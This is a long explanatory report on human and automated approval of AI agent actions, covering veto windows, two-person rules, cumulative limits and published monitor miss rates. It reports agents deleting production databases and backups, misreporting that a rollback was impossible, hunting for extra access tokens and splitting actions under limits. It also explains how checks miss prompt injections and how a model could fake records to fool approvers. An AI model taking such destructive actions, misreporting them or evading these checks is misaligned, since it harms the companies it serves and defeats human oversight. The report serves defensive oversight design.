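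The success of package cooldowns probably overstates what an ordinary veto window would achieve for AI agents. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting works because other people install the new version first, get hacked and raise the alarm. Security companies also scan new packages, so victims aren't the only source of warnings. But an agent's queued deletion has no earlier victims and no outside companies looking for it, so only the people and programs the company has assigned are watching.

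*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days. Fewer than 10% used any of the settings that allow different delays for major and minor updates. Most customers of agent tools probably won't adjust the delay to the risk of each action either, so developers should choose their defaults carefully.

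Banks in the United Kingdom use a more selective delay. Since October 2024, they have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Ordinary payments go through as usual, which limits the disruption. But a hold helps only if the bank is already suspicious, whereas a veto window also covers actions that looked fine to the approver.

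### What waiting costs

A veto window delays every harmless action to stop a few harmful ones. Suppose again that one proposal in a thousand is harmful and that a lone approver uses the combined-effect screen. With the values in the first column of the table, a 24-hour window would delay about 6,800 harmless actions by a day for each harmful one it stopped. Extending the window to 48 hours would delay about 50,000 harmless actions by another day for each additional harmful one stopped. A company could hardly justify these delays for everything an agent does, but it could for a small set of actions with a much higher risk of serious harm.

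Waiting is dangerous when the delayed action is a repair. In 2021, a faulty update caused Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service whose token holders vote on changes, to pay out far too many of its tokens. Its rules required about a week of voting and waiting before any change could take effect, so users could go on claiming the excess while the repair was pending.

A developer who waits a week before installing every package update also waits a week for fixes to known security holes. GitHub therefore exempts security updates from Dependabot's default delay.

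Removing the power to make changes altogether makes bugs harder to fix. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) compares designs for software that holds digital assets. In the strictest, nobody can alter the rules, so the only remedy for a bug is to set up a new system and move the assets, if they can still be moved. A less strict design allows changes to some settings after at least seven days and with five of nine approvals. That makes repairs possible but also creates a power that an attacker could capture.

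### Emergency overrides

Most organizations that impose a delay also need a way to bypass it. Asymmetric Research, a security company, recommends in its controls for Solana projects that the delay be proportional to an action's impact and that the conditions for bypassing it be explicit. Setting those conditions in advance matters because someone with a full disk and a waiting manager will find it easy to believe that their case is an emergency.

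Overrides can easily become the normal route, as bypass mode has for some Claude Code users. Each use saves someone a day, and most uses do no visible harm because most actions are harmless. If a share *v* of harmful actions goes through the override, the window stops only

*(1 − v) · q · (1 − e^(−rT))*

With *v* at 30%, the 24-hour window in the first column stops 36% of harmful actions instead of 52%. That figure holds only if harmful actions end up on the fast route by chance, and an attacker would choose it deliberately. *on dependency cooldowns* describes how someone who controls a package could report a security flaw in an old version so that the malicious new version counts as an urgent fix and skips the wait. At Drift, every administrative change by the council took effect at once, so there was no delay to avoid.

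One remedy is to limit what the override can do. The design with no power to change the rules can include an emergency function that stops new deposits and lets owners withdraw what they already have. If the people who control it turn malicious, they can block new deposits but can't take anyone's assets. A company could similarly let one person suspend an agent or revoke its access immediately, while keeping the delay on deletions and payments for everyone.

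Some rules allow no exceptions to the delay for the most far-reaching changes. Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1*, an early charter for a blockchain network, requires a 14-day wait before every upgrade, even one the council makes in response to an emergency. The Optimism Foundation can veto the upgrade during that time. This prevents an attacker from using an emergency procedure to avoid the wait, but it could also leave a serious bug in place for two weeks.

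If an override has to allow irreversible actions, it should be harder to use than the normal route, for example by requiring four approvals instead of two. The company should also review every use afterwards and track what share of actions go through the override. If that share keeps rising, the normal delay is probably too long or applies to too many actions.

### Agent actions that cannot wait

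Some actions lose their value within minutes. An agent that finds an intruder using a stolen password has to lock the account immediately, and one that finds a secret key on a public website has to disable the key. Restarting a failed service and closing a security hole that attackers are already using are just as urgent. In these cases, a veto window would give the attacker more time or prolong the failure.

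Many urgent tasks have a reversible part that can go ahead at once and an irreversible part that can wait. The agent can lock the intruder's account immediately and wait until the next day before deleting it. If the storage server will be full within the hour, the agent can solve the engineer's problem by moving the old backups to another disk, and their deletion can wait for the full delay.

A few actions are both urgent and irreversible, such as accepting a price that is valid for thirty seconds. A veto window can't help with these, so the company has to approve them beforehand, set limits such as a maximum amount, or deny the agent that power.

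## Which actions need more than one person, and what can a machine check?

Two approvers and a day's delay are impractical for most of what an agent does, so a company has to decide in advance which actions require them. The most important factors are whether and how quickly someone can undo the action, how many people and systems it affects, and how much money or data is at stake.

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, sorts actions into five levels along these lines. The table applies the levels to the engineer's company.

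| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom it affects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log file | It changes nothing | Nobody else | Runs automatically |
| Edit code in the agent's own copy | Yes, in seconds | Nobody else | Runs automatically, with a record of the changes |
| Share a draft change with colleagues | Yes | Colleagues | Runs, and someone gets a notice |
| Email a customer or release new software | Only partly | Customers | One person approves the exact action |
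| Destroy the company's backups | No | The company and all its customers | Two people approve |

At the top level, the lecture also allows a "break-glass" route, an emergency override with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. An action's level doesn't depend on its technical difficulty, so a one-line deletion can belong at the top level and a thousand-line draft in the middle.

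The command alone often doesn't determine the level of risk. Deleting old backups is a moderate risk if someone has tested a newer copy on another system, and a disaster if the old ones are the only copies. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same call to the cloud provider also wiped the backups stored with the database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. It would have been wrong to class the deletion as reversible because backups existed.

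The agent's word on whether an action can be reversed isn't enough either. The lecture describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

Some read actions also belong above the bottom level. Anthropic recorded a case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Reading a token lets the agent do things nobody meant it to do, even though the reading itself changes nothing.

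The earlier figures show roughly when a second approver is worth the time. When one proposal in a thousand was harmful, preventing one harmful action with a second approver took about 72 hours of work. If sorting gathers riskier actions into a group where one in a hundred is harmful, that falls to about seven hours. Sorting therefore reduces both the number of second approvals and the work needed to prevent each harmful action, provided it puts actions in the right group.

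When an agent uses hundreds of tools, software has to do this sorting, and it makes mistakes. Yan had a model use tools' names and descriptions to label them by consequence, such as spending or deleting. The test set included many ambiguous tools. In a simulation of rules that banned one kind of action, the labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the software sent uncertain cases to a person, 11% of the tools that should have been stopped still got through without review.

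The model also labelled each tool as a whole rather than each use of it. This would work poorly for the command line, where the same tool can list files or delete them.

### How small actions slip under a limit

Suppose the company requires two approvers for any deletion of more than 50 files, and the folder holds 200 backups. An agent can delete them in four batches of 50 without needing a second approver. It could do this without trying to evade the rule, because agents usually work in small steps, and one that has just hit a limit may try something smaller.

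Refunds add up in the same way. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested agents in a simulated online shop, where some tasks involved compensating customers for late deliveries up to an annual cap. In one run, the agent made four refunds to a customer in consecutive steps, of €134.10, €26.55, €26.97 and €2.66. The refunds were correct, but a rule that covered only single refunds above €150 would not have applied to any of them, though they totalled €190.28. An agent following planted instructions could keep making refunds below the limit until the account was empty.

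The limit should therefore count cumulative effect. If *v* is the size of the proposed action, *S* the total of similar actions over a recent period and *B* the limit, the action needs a second approver when

*v + S > B*

With a limit of $2,000 a day, an agent that issues $400 refunds can make five before the sixth needs a second person.

*S* has to include requests still waiting to run, or an agent could submit twenty at once while the total is still zero. The period should be the last 24 hours, because if the limit reset at midnight, an agent could use all of it just before midnight and again just after. The software should also keep totals for each customer, account or folder across all agents and sessions. Otherwise, the requester could get around the limit by dividing the work among several agents.

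For backups, it is safer to set a minimum that must remain. For example, a rule could require the company to always have at least three backups that it has successfully restored, including one less than a day old. This rule gives the same protection whether the agent deletes 200 files at once or one at a time.

A cumulative limit will sometimes stop harmless work, for example when a late shipment leads to a hundred legitimate refunds in an afternoon. Approving the whole batch at once, from a list of customers and amounts, would be quicker than approving each refund separately and would show the approver the total.

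Anthropic's automated check deals with part of this problem by treating a chain of commands as one action. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates what the script does. For separate actions spread over a day, a running total is more dependable than a model's judgment because the sum is always correct.

### What reaches an automated check

Most agent actions don't reach the automated check. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and anything the user's narrow rules permit, without this check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which people can review later in the project's history. A model checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of helper agents.

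The model then applies more than twenty default block rules. They cover:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- trusting code or services that the user never mentioned
- skipping review on shared systems

The check also considers a few exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. A vague request doesn't authorize a mass deletion. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the check should block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

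When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If there is nobody to ask, it ends the session.

Whether an action by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gets reviewed depends mainly on where it happens. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can use. Routine actions inside the sandbox run without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second model reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, such as editing files elsewhere or opening a new website.

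*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

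Sorting actions by location is simple to enforce, but it can miss a serious consequence. If the company's backups were in the sandbox, where the agent can edit files freely, deleting them might never trigger a review. The sandbox therefore has to exclude anything the company can't do without.

### How often the checks are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the share of harmful actions that their checks missed.

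| Check | Test set | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that overstepped | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% before changes, 7% after |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that overstepped | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

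The March version of Anthropic's check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes because it was measured on actions from real work, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the model might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The model has to judge how far a person's permission extends, so better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this.

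The fall from 12% to 7% followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo shared attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic gave the check more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The check caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The 7% covers both shared and unseen attacks, so it may make the check look slightly better than it is. It also doesn't show an improvement on the 17%, because that figure came from different cases.

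OpenAI's low miss rate for prompt injections covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the check missed 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues write that most of these misses were too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with the check. Still, deletion is the relevant risk for the backups.

OpenAI's figures on harmless actions are harder to interpret. The check approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. But people approve many harmful actions, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals.

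An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of what OpenAI's check, Auto-review, adds. Trajectory Labs used planted instructions in 720 attempts to hijack an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 137 succeeded when the agent had full access and no review, compared with 42 when Auto-review was on. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without Anthropic's check, so the evaluation shows little about what that check adds.

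Neither company says its check is enough for the most serious actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it isn't designed to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

### What happens when people write the rules

A company could avoid many approval decisions by having people set rules beforehand. Yan's study of 113 people compared this approach with approving each action and with automated review. Before a simulated day began, 35 participants set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

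The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1 points). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules were weak largely because participants used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant then attempted 245 overstepping actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133.

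Participants also often went against their earlier preferences. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, but had set a rule that it should ask first. When the assistant asked, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Firmer rules would have helped in one category, access to private information. Every such attempt in the simulation was unnecessary, but only 10 of the 35 people chose "never". If everyone had, 36 fewer overstepping actions would have run, reducing the share that ran from 60% to 46%. That is close to the 40% among people who approved each action, and the rule would not have blocked anything the assistant needed to do.

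"Never" rules worked worse for categories that mixed necessary and unnecessary actions, where they blocked 11 necessary actions. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as letting the agent message one familiar recipient but requiring it to ask before messaging new ones. For a company, an "ask" rule should also specify whom to ask.

The automated review in the study flagged all seven overstepping actions, but people still approved almost half of those requests. It may be better to send a flagged action to someone other than the requester, or to block it until the requester gives a more specific instruction.

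### Can a model be the second approver?

An automated check could count as one of two required approvals, with a person giving the other. Anthropic's check rarely blocks harmless actions, and its block rate stayed level through long sessions.

The next table combines the error rates of a person using the combined-effect screen with those of Anthropic's March check. The rates come from different tasks, so the results are only illustrative.

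| Approval required from | Harmful approved, independent errors | Harmful approved, correlation of 0.5 | Harmless refused, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 24.2% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| Two people | 5.9% | 15.0% | 26.4% |
| One person and the check | 4.1% | 12.2% | 14.5% |

If one proposal in a thousand were harmful and errors were independent, the check would waste about 34 minutes on needless refusals for each harmful action it prevented, compared with 72 hours for a second person. It would be worth adding to almost any human approval, even if it made many of the same errors as the person.

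A greater concern is overlap with the agent. The check has to catch the agent's own mistakes, and a similar model may find the same mistakes convincing. Suppose the agent and the check each misjudge a share *m* of harmful actions, and their errors have correlation *c*. The check then misses this share of the harmful actions that the agent wrongly thinks are fine:

*m + c(1 − m)*

If *m* is 10% and the errors are independent, the check misses 10% of the agent's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured correlations between 15 openly available models from their internal activity as they processed true and false claims. By one method, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, the check would miss 42% and 33% of the agent's mistakes, respectively.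 A check that misses 10% of harmful actions on a general test could therefore miss far more of the mistakes made by the agent it checks.

Using another developer's model may help less than this suggests. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse. A less accurate second model can cancel out the benefit of making different mistakes. The study tested judgments about facts, and decisions about actions may differ. Still, a company should probably put a checking model's accuracy on the agent's real errors ahead of who developed it.

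Anthropic's 17% miss rate already includes some of this overlap, because Claude agents took the 52 actions and a Claude model judged them. Tests with synthetic attacks don't measure the overlap in the same way, which may be one reason their miss rates are lower.

Adding models gives diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel gave about as much information as two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random starting point of training didn't remove the shared errors.

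How a developer sets up the check also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated their own actions as safer when reviewing them in the same conversation that produced them. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed planted instructions. Presenting the action in a fresh conversation largely avoided the problem, and telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a separate model call for the check.

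There is also encouraging evidence that AI models can check the actions of AI agents. Canale and Soulis had five models review each irreversible action in the simulated shop before it ran. Each model intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and in one to eight of the 25 that were going well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, was one of the two best reviewers, although it had also run the agent in about two-thirds of the failures. A second look can evidently catch many honest mistakes, at least when written policies make the right action clear. The result is little evidence of how well review would work on an agent that is trying to deceive its reviewer.

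AI reviews of agent-written code already often come from the same product that wrote it. Among agent-written changes that received an AI review, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own, Amazon Q 91.8% and Devin 76.5%. One product can contain models from several developers, so these figures don't show how often a model reviewed its own work.

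Checks that read the same records can also fail together, so *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) recommends giving them different records and basing at least one check on fixed rules that persuasive text can't influence.

A stronger reason to keep a second person for the most serious actions is that a machine check can treat the user's request as authorization. Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks both give weight to what the user asked for, and OpenAI's approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them. If a dishonest engineer tells the agent to delete every backup, the check may allow it because the engineer asked. A hard deny could stop this, but then nobody could delete the backups through the agent even for a good reason. A second person can ask the engineer why, and may know something about the backups that isn't in the record.

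A machine check therefore works well alongside a single approver for emails, releases and ordinary payments. Destroying backups should require two approvers as well as the check. In both cases, approvers should decide before they learn that the action has passed the check.

### Who may change the sorting?

If one person can move the backup deletion from "two approvers" to "automatic", that person can approve it alone. The simplest safeguard is to require as many approvals to lower an action's level as to take the action. One person should be enough to raise the level, as with a veto.

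This rule also has to cover changes to the settings that determine when it applies. Otherwise, someone could avoid it by raising a spending limit, shortening the period for counting refunds, or relabelling a production database as a test system. Claude Code, for example, lets users and administrators specify which storage locations and services the check should trust. Adding one makes the check treat an upload it would have blocked as ordinary.

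Access rights can also exempt a person from the rules without anyone changing the rules. In the Kiro case at Amazon, The Decoder relays a report that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need the second approval normally required. Amazon promised peer reviews afterwards, but The Stack points out that it didn't specify who counts as a peer. A rule requiring two approvers also needs to specify this.

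Users of coding agents often lower the level of approval an action needs. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve a type of action for the rest of a session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and most of these rules were about as broad as the `python` one. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

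Administrators can set Claude Code's default mode for a whole organization, so individual users don't choose the mode they start in. But the administrator's choice may itself need a second approver.

The agent must not be able to change the rules either. Anthropic's default block rules cover an agent's attempts to edit its own permission settings, but the model that enforces them can make mistakes. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies to enforce the levels at a gateway outside the agent. At Replit, the user had repeatedly told the agent to freeze all changes, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had working credentials for the live database.

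Even a well-protected rule in the agent's software covers only actions that pass through that software. UT Austin notes that a scheduled program that calls an outside service directly never triggers the coding tool's permission prompts. For the backups, the company should put the two-person requirement on the storage system, where it applies to the agent, the engineer and any script either of them writes.

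## How do the designs compare on the same decision?

Suppose the engineer's agent again asks to delete the database backups older than 90 days, and the company can choose among six ways of approving the request. If only one person approves, that person is the engineer who gave the agent its task, and any second person the company adds is a colleague.

- **Rationale:** the engineer decides after reading the agent's case for the deletion.
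- **Record:** the engineer sees the exact action and facts recorded by separate software, but no rationale.
- **Brief:** the engineer reads the rationale and writes a brief, and the colleague decides from it.
- **Two approvers:** the engineer and the colleague decide separately from the same record, and both must agree.
- **Record and window:** the engineer decides from the record, and others then have 24 hours to cancel.
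- **Two records and window:** the engineer and the colleague decide separately from different records, both must agree, and others then have 24 hours to cancel.

### What goes into the calculation

In the next table, "measured" figures come from people approving an agent's actions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, though none of those actions was a backup deletion. "Borrowed" figures come from other kinds of task, and "assumed" figures are guesses.

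| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved from a short description | 55.0% | Measured |
| Increase when the approver also reads a one-sided rationale | 3.8 points | Borrowed (exam answers) |
| Harmful requests approved from the record | 24.2% | Measured |
| Harmless requests refused, short description | 8.3% | Measured |
| Harmless requests refused, record | 14.2% | Measured |
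| Time to read the description or the record | 16 or 33 seconds | Measured |
| Extra time to read the rationale | 15 seconds | Assumed |
| Readers who accept the agent's wrong position | 63% | Borrowed (COVID-19 claims) |
| Harmful requests approved after an unpersuaded reader's brief | 10% | Assumed |
| Harmful requests approved after a persuaded reader's brief | 24% to 90% | Assumed |
| Harmless requests refused after a brief | 8% to 14% | Assumed |
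| Time to question the agent and write a brief | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Correlation between approvers' errors, same record | 0.5 | Borrowed (breast screening) |
| Correlation between approvers' errors, different records | 0.25 | Assumed |
| Harmful deletions that watchers would ever notice | 60%, after 12 hours on average | Assumed |
| Harmless deletions that watchers cancel | 2% | Assumed |
| Watchers' total time per deletion | 1 minute | Assumed |
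| Time for the colleague to respond | 1 hour | Assumed |

The quorum and delay formulas from earlier sections then give these results.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests that run | Harmless requests refused | Staff time per request | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 59% | 8% | 0.5 min | Under a minute |
| Record | 24% | 14% | 0.6 min | Under a minute |
| Brief | 19% to 60% | 8% to 14% | 10.6 min | 70 minutes |
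| Two approvers | 15% | 20% | 1.1 min | 1 hour |
| Record and window | 12% | 16% | 1.4 min | 24 hours |
| Two records and window | 5% | 25% | 1.9 min | 25 hours |

Replacing the rationale with a record prevents more harm than any other single step and adds almost no reading time, but it causes more needless refusals.

The brief has a wide range because nobody has tested it with AI agents. It beats a lone approver who has the record only if the colleague still refuses at least two-thirds of harmful requests after being briefed by an engineer whom the agent has persuaded. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* suggests that the second person decides better when the first is more accurate. Second readers, who made the final decision, were right 85.0% of the time when a radiologist had read the scan first and 80.8% of the time when a less accurate AI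 system had.

Suppose one deletion request in a hundred is harmful and a needless refusal wastes two minutes. If the engineer already has a record, adding the colleague takes about 12 hours of staff time for each harmful deletion prevented. Adding the window instead also takes about 12 hours, mostly because watchers have to read the notices, and it delays about 680 harmless deletions by a day. If the record and window are both already in place, adding a second record takes about 16 hours for each further harmful deletion prevented.

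For backups, those drawbacks are small compared with a loss like the one at PocketOS. Waiting a day to delete old files usually only uses some extra disk space. The same delay would be much harder to justify for 680 customer refunds.

### When a second approver beats a veto window

A second approver and a veto window both give someone a chance to catch what the engineer missed. If each approver misses a share *m* of harmful requests and their errors have correlation *c*, the colleague catches this share of the engineer's mistakes:

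*(1 − c) · (1 − m)*

With the inputs above, the colleague catches 38% of them and the window catches 52%. Which one catches more depends heavily on the correlation, and in evidence from other tasks it ranges from almost zero to about 0.8.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched blurred images for a rare target letter. When two people searched separately, each found about half of the targets and together they found 71%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.07. Pairing up the people who approved every action in Yan's experiment gives a correlation of about 0.15, but this falls to about zero without the airport call that most of them allowed.

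Radiologists' mistakes overlap much more. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 breast scans that two radiologists had read without seeing each other's decisions. Of the 866 cancers that were diagnosed within about two years, the first reader found 616 and the second found another 82. The second reader also flagged 530 women without cancer whom the first had cleared. If both readers miss cancers equally often, the correlation between their misses is about 0.54.

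In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, adding a second reader raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to only 68.6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the two readers' misses. But the pairs settled disagreements by discussion, so some of the apparent correlation may come from one reader talking the other out of a correct answer.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Harmful requests two approvers let through | Share of the engineer's mistakes a window must catch to do better |
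|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek | 0.07 | 7% | 70% |
| Yan | 0.15 | 9% | 64% |
| Coolen and colleagues | 0.54 | 16% | 35% |
| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | 0.8 | 21% | 15% |

At the assumed 52%, the window does better than a second approver if the correlation is above about 0.32. For the backups, the higher end of the range is probably more realistic, because a colleague looking at the same record may, like the engineer, not think to ask whether the nightly job still works.

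Hiding the approvers' votes from each other is sensible but won't remove this overlap, which occurred among Coolen's radiologists even though they couldn't see each other's decisions. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared hidden and visible decisions in English screening records for 1.1 million women. When the first reader had flagged a woman's first scan, the second also flagged it 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared the scan, visibility made almost no difference. Seeing a colleague's approval may likewise have little influence when nearly every request is approved. However, the screening centers that hid decisions may have differed from the others in other ways.

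Choosing approvers with different attitudes to risk may not help much either. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. If both had to approve, the cautious reviewer's judgment would usually decide the outcome. A colleague who knows different facts about the backups would be more useful than one who is only more cautious.

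The comparison also depends on how attentive the approvers are. If they were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, a window that caught one mistake in six would do better than a second approver.

### When nobody looks during the window

The next table shows results for different chances that watchers would ever notice a harmful deletion, with the other inputs unchanged. Without a window, two approvers who share a record let through 15% of harmful deletions.

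| Chance that watchers would ever notice | Record and window | Two records and window |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 10% |
| 30% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 12% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 2% |

The window beats a second approver only if this chance is above about 44%. The assumed 60% may be too high, because a watcher is effectively a second approver whose silence counts as a yes. A colleague who would catch 38% of the engineer's mistakes when required to answer wouldn't catch 52% when free to ignore the notice. To catch 52%, the window needs several watchers, a watcher who knows something the approvers don't, or software that compares the deletion with the company's rules.

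If nobody receives a notice, the window may be almost useless. The security company Mandiant reports that victims were the first to find evidence in 52% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, and that the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days. At those rates, a 24-hour window would catch about 2.5% of the engineer's mistakes. Intruders try to hide, so this estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

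An undo window, in which a deletion takes effect at once but stays reversible, can make harm easier to notice. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), an AI agent deleted a production database using an access token it had found on a developer's machine. Railway, a cloud company, then made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. A two-day undo window would protect backups much less than a live database, because customers complain within minutes when a live database disappears, while nothing breaks after backups disappear until someone needs one.

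### Which failures each arrangement stops

Error rates differ greatly between kinds of failure, which an average doesn't show. The ratings below are judgments rather than measurements. "If watched" means the arrangement depends on someone using the veto window.

| Failure | Rationale | Record | Brief | Two approvers | Record and window | Two records and window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Weak | Good | Partial | Good | Good | Good |
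| Overreach | Partial | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Planted instructions | Weak | Good | Partial | Good | Good | Good |
| Persuasive model with its own aim | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Tired approver | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | If watched | Good |
| Approver in bad faith | Weak | Weak | Weak | Good | If watched | Good |
| False display | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | If watched | Good |

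A record gives only partial protection against a persuasive model with its own aim, because the model can change the facts as well as describe them. Before asking to delete the old backups, it could add an empty file to the folder and name it as a database backup. The record would correctly list a new file from an hour ago, and both approvers might conclude that the backups were working. Different records help if one of them shows the result of restoring the newest backup.

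The brief offers weak protection against bad faith even though it involves two people, because only the colleague's decision counts. A colleague who wants the backups gone can approve the deletion whatever the engineer writes.

A recovery window doesn't fully solve this problem, because a dishonest administrator may be able to shorten it. Microsoft warns that someone with a backup administrator's credentials can reduce how long deleted backups remain recoverable, unless the company has locked that setting. Requiring a second administrator to approve such changes prevents one administrator from making them alone.

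But in the procedure Microsoft describes, the second administrator temporarily gives the first a role that allows critical operations, rather than approving one exact deletion. The second administrator should withdraw the role afterwards. Until then, the first administrator, or an agent using their credentials, might delete more than the two had discussed. The control also covers only the stored backups, so it wouldn't stop anyone from deleting the live database.

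### The case for a single approver

People often check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. Cymek reviews experiments in which people monitored an automated chemical plant and checked its decisions less often when they had a partner. In one experiment, the pairs together checked no more than a person working alone. In another study, people spent less time reviewing a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had reviewed it first. Adding a second approver may therefore not increase the total amount of checking.

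A single approver also can't rely on a colleague to catch a harmful request, whereas two approvers can each rely on the other. Cymek cites interviews in which health workers described this happening with double-checks of drug doses. They also described skipping the check under time pressure and deferring to senior staff. If the company plants a harmful request as a test, having a single approver also lets it know who missed the request.

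Finally, requiring only one person's approval is faster. The engineer can answer in under a minute, while the colleague may be in a meeting and then has to work out from the written request what the engineer wanted.

However, two approvers can each pay less attention than one person would alone and still do better together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each approver's error rate would have to rise from 24% to about 36% before the pair did no better than one careful person. If their errors are independent, it would have to rise to 49%. In Cymek's own experiments, people who searched separately put in as much effort as people working alone. When second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9, but the pairs still found far more targets than individuals did. People who search images for an hour in a laboratory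 may be more diligent than approvers who get the same request every week, so a company should test whether its own approvers slacken.

A single approver works best when they know the system, the software can show the action's whole effect, and a mistake is easy to reverse. Suitable actions include releasing a change the team can roll back, restarting a service, and making a small refund within a daily limit. One person is also the right choice for urgent steps that are easy to undo, such as locking an account an intruder is using.

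One approver can also do well when an automated check sends them only a few unusual requests. In a case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and left the next step to the user. The user only needed to know that the report was internal, so a second person would have added little.

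The engineer could approve even the backup deletion alone if the company keeps the deleted backup recoverable long enough for a test restore to reveal that no newer backup works. A mistaken deletion would then require some recovery work, but the company wouldn't lose its data. Microsoft's backup service keeps deleted backups recoverable for 14 days by default, and companies can extend this to 180 days. Shortening the recovery period or erasing the retained copies early should still take two people.
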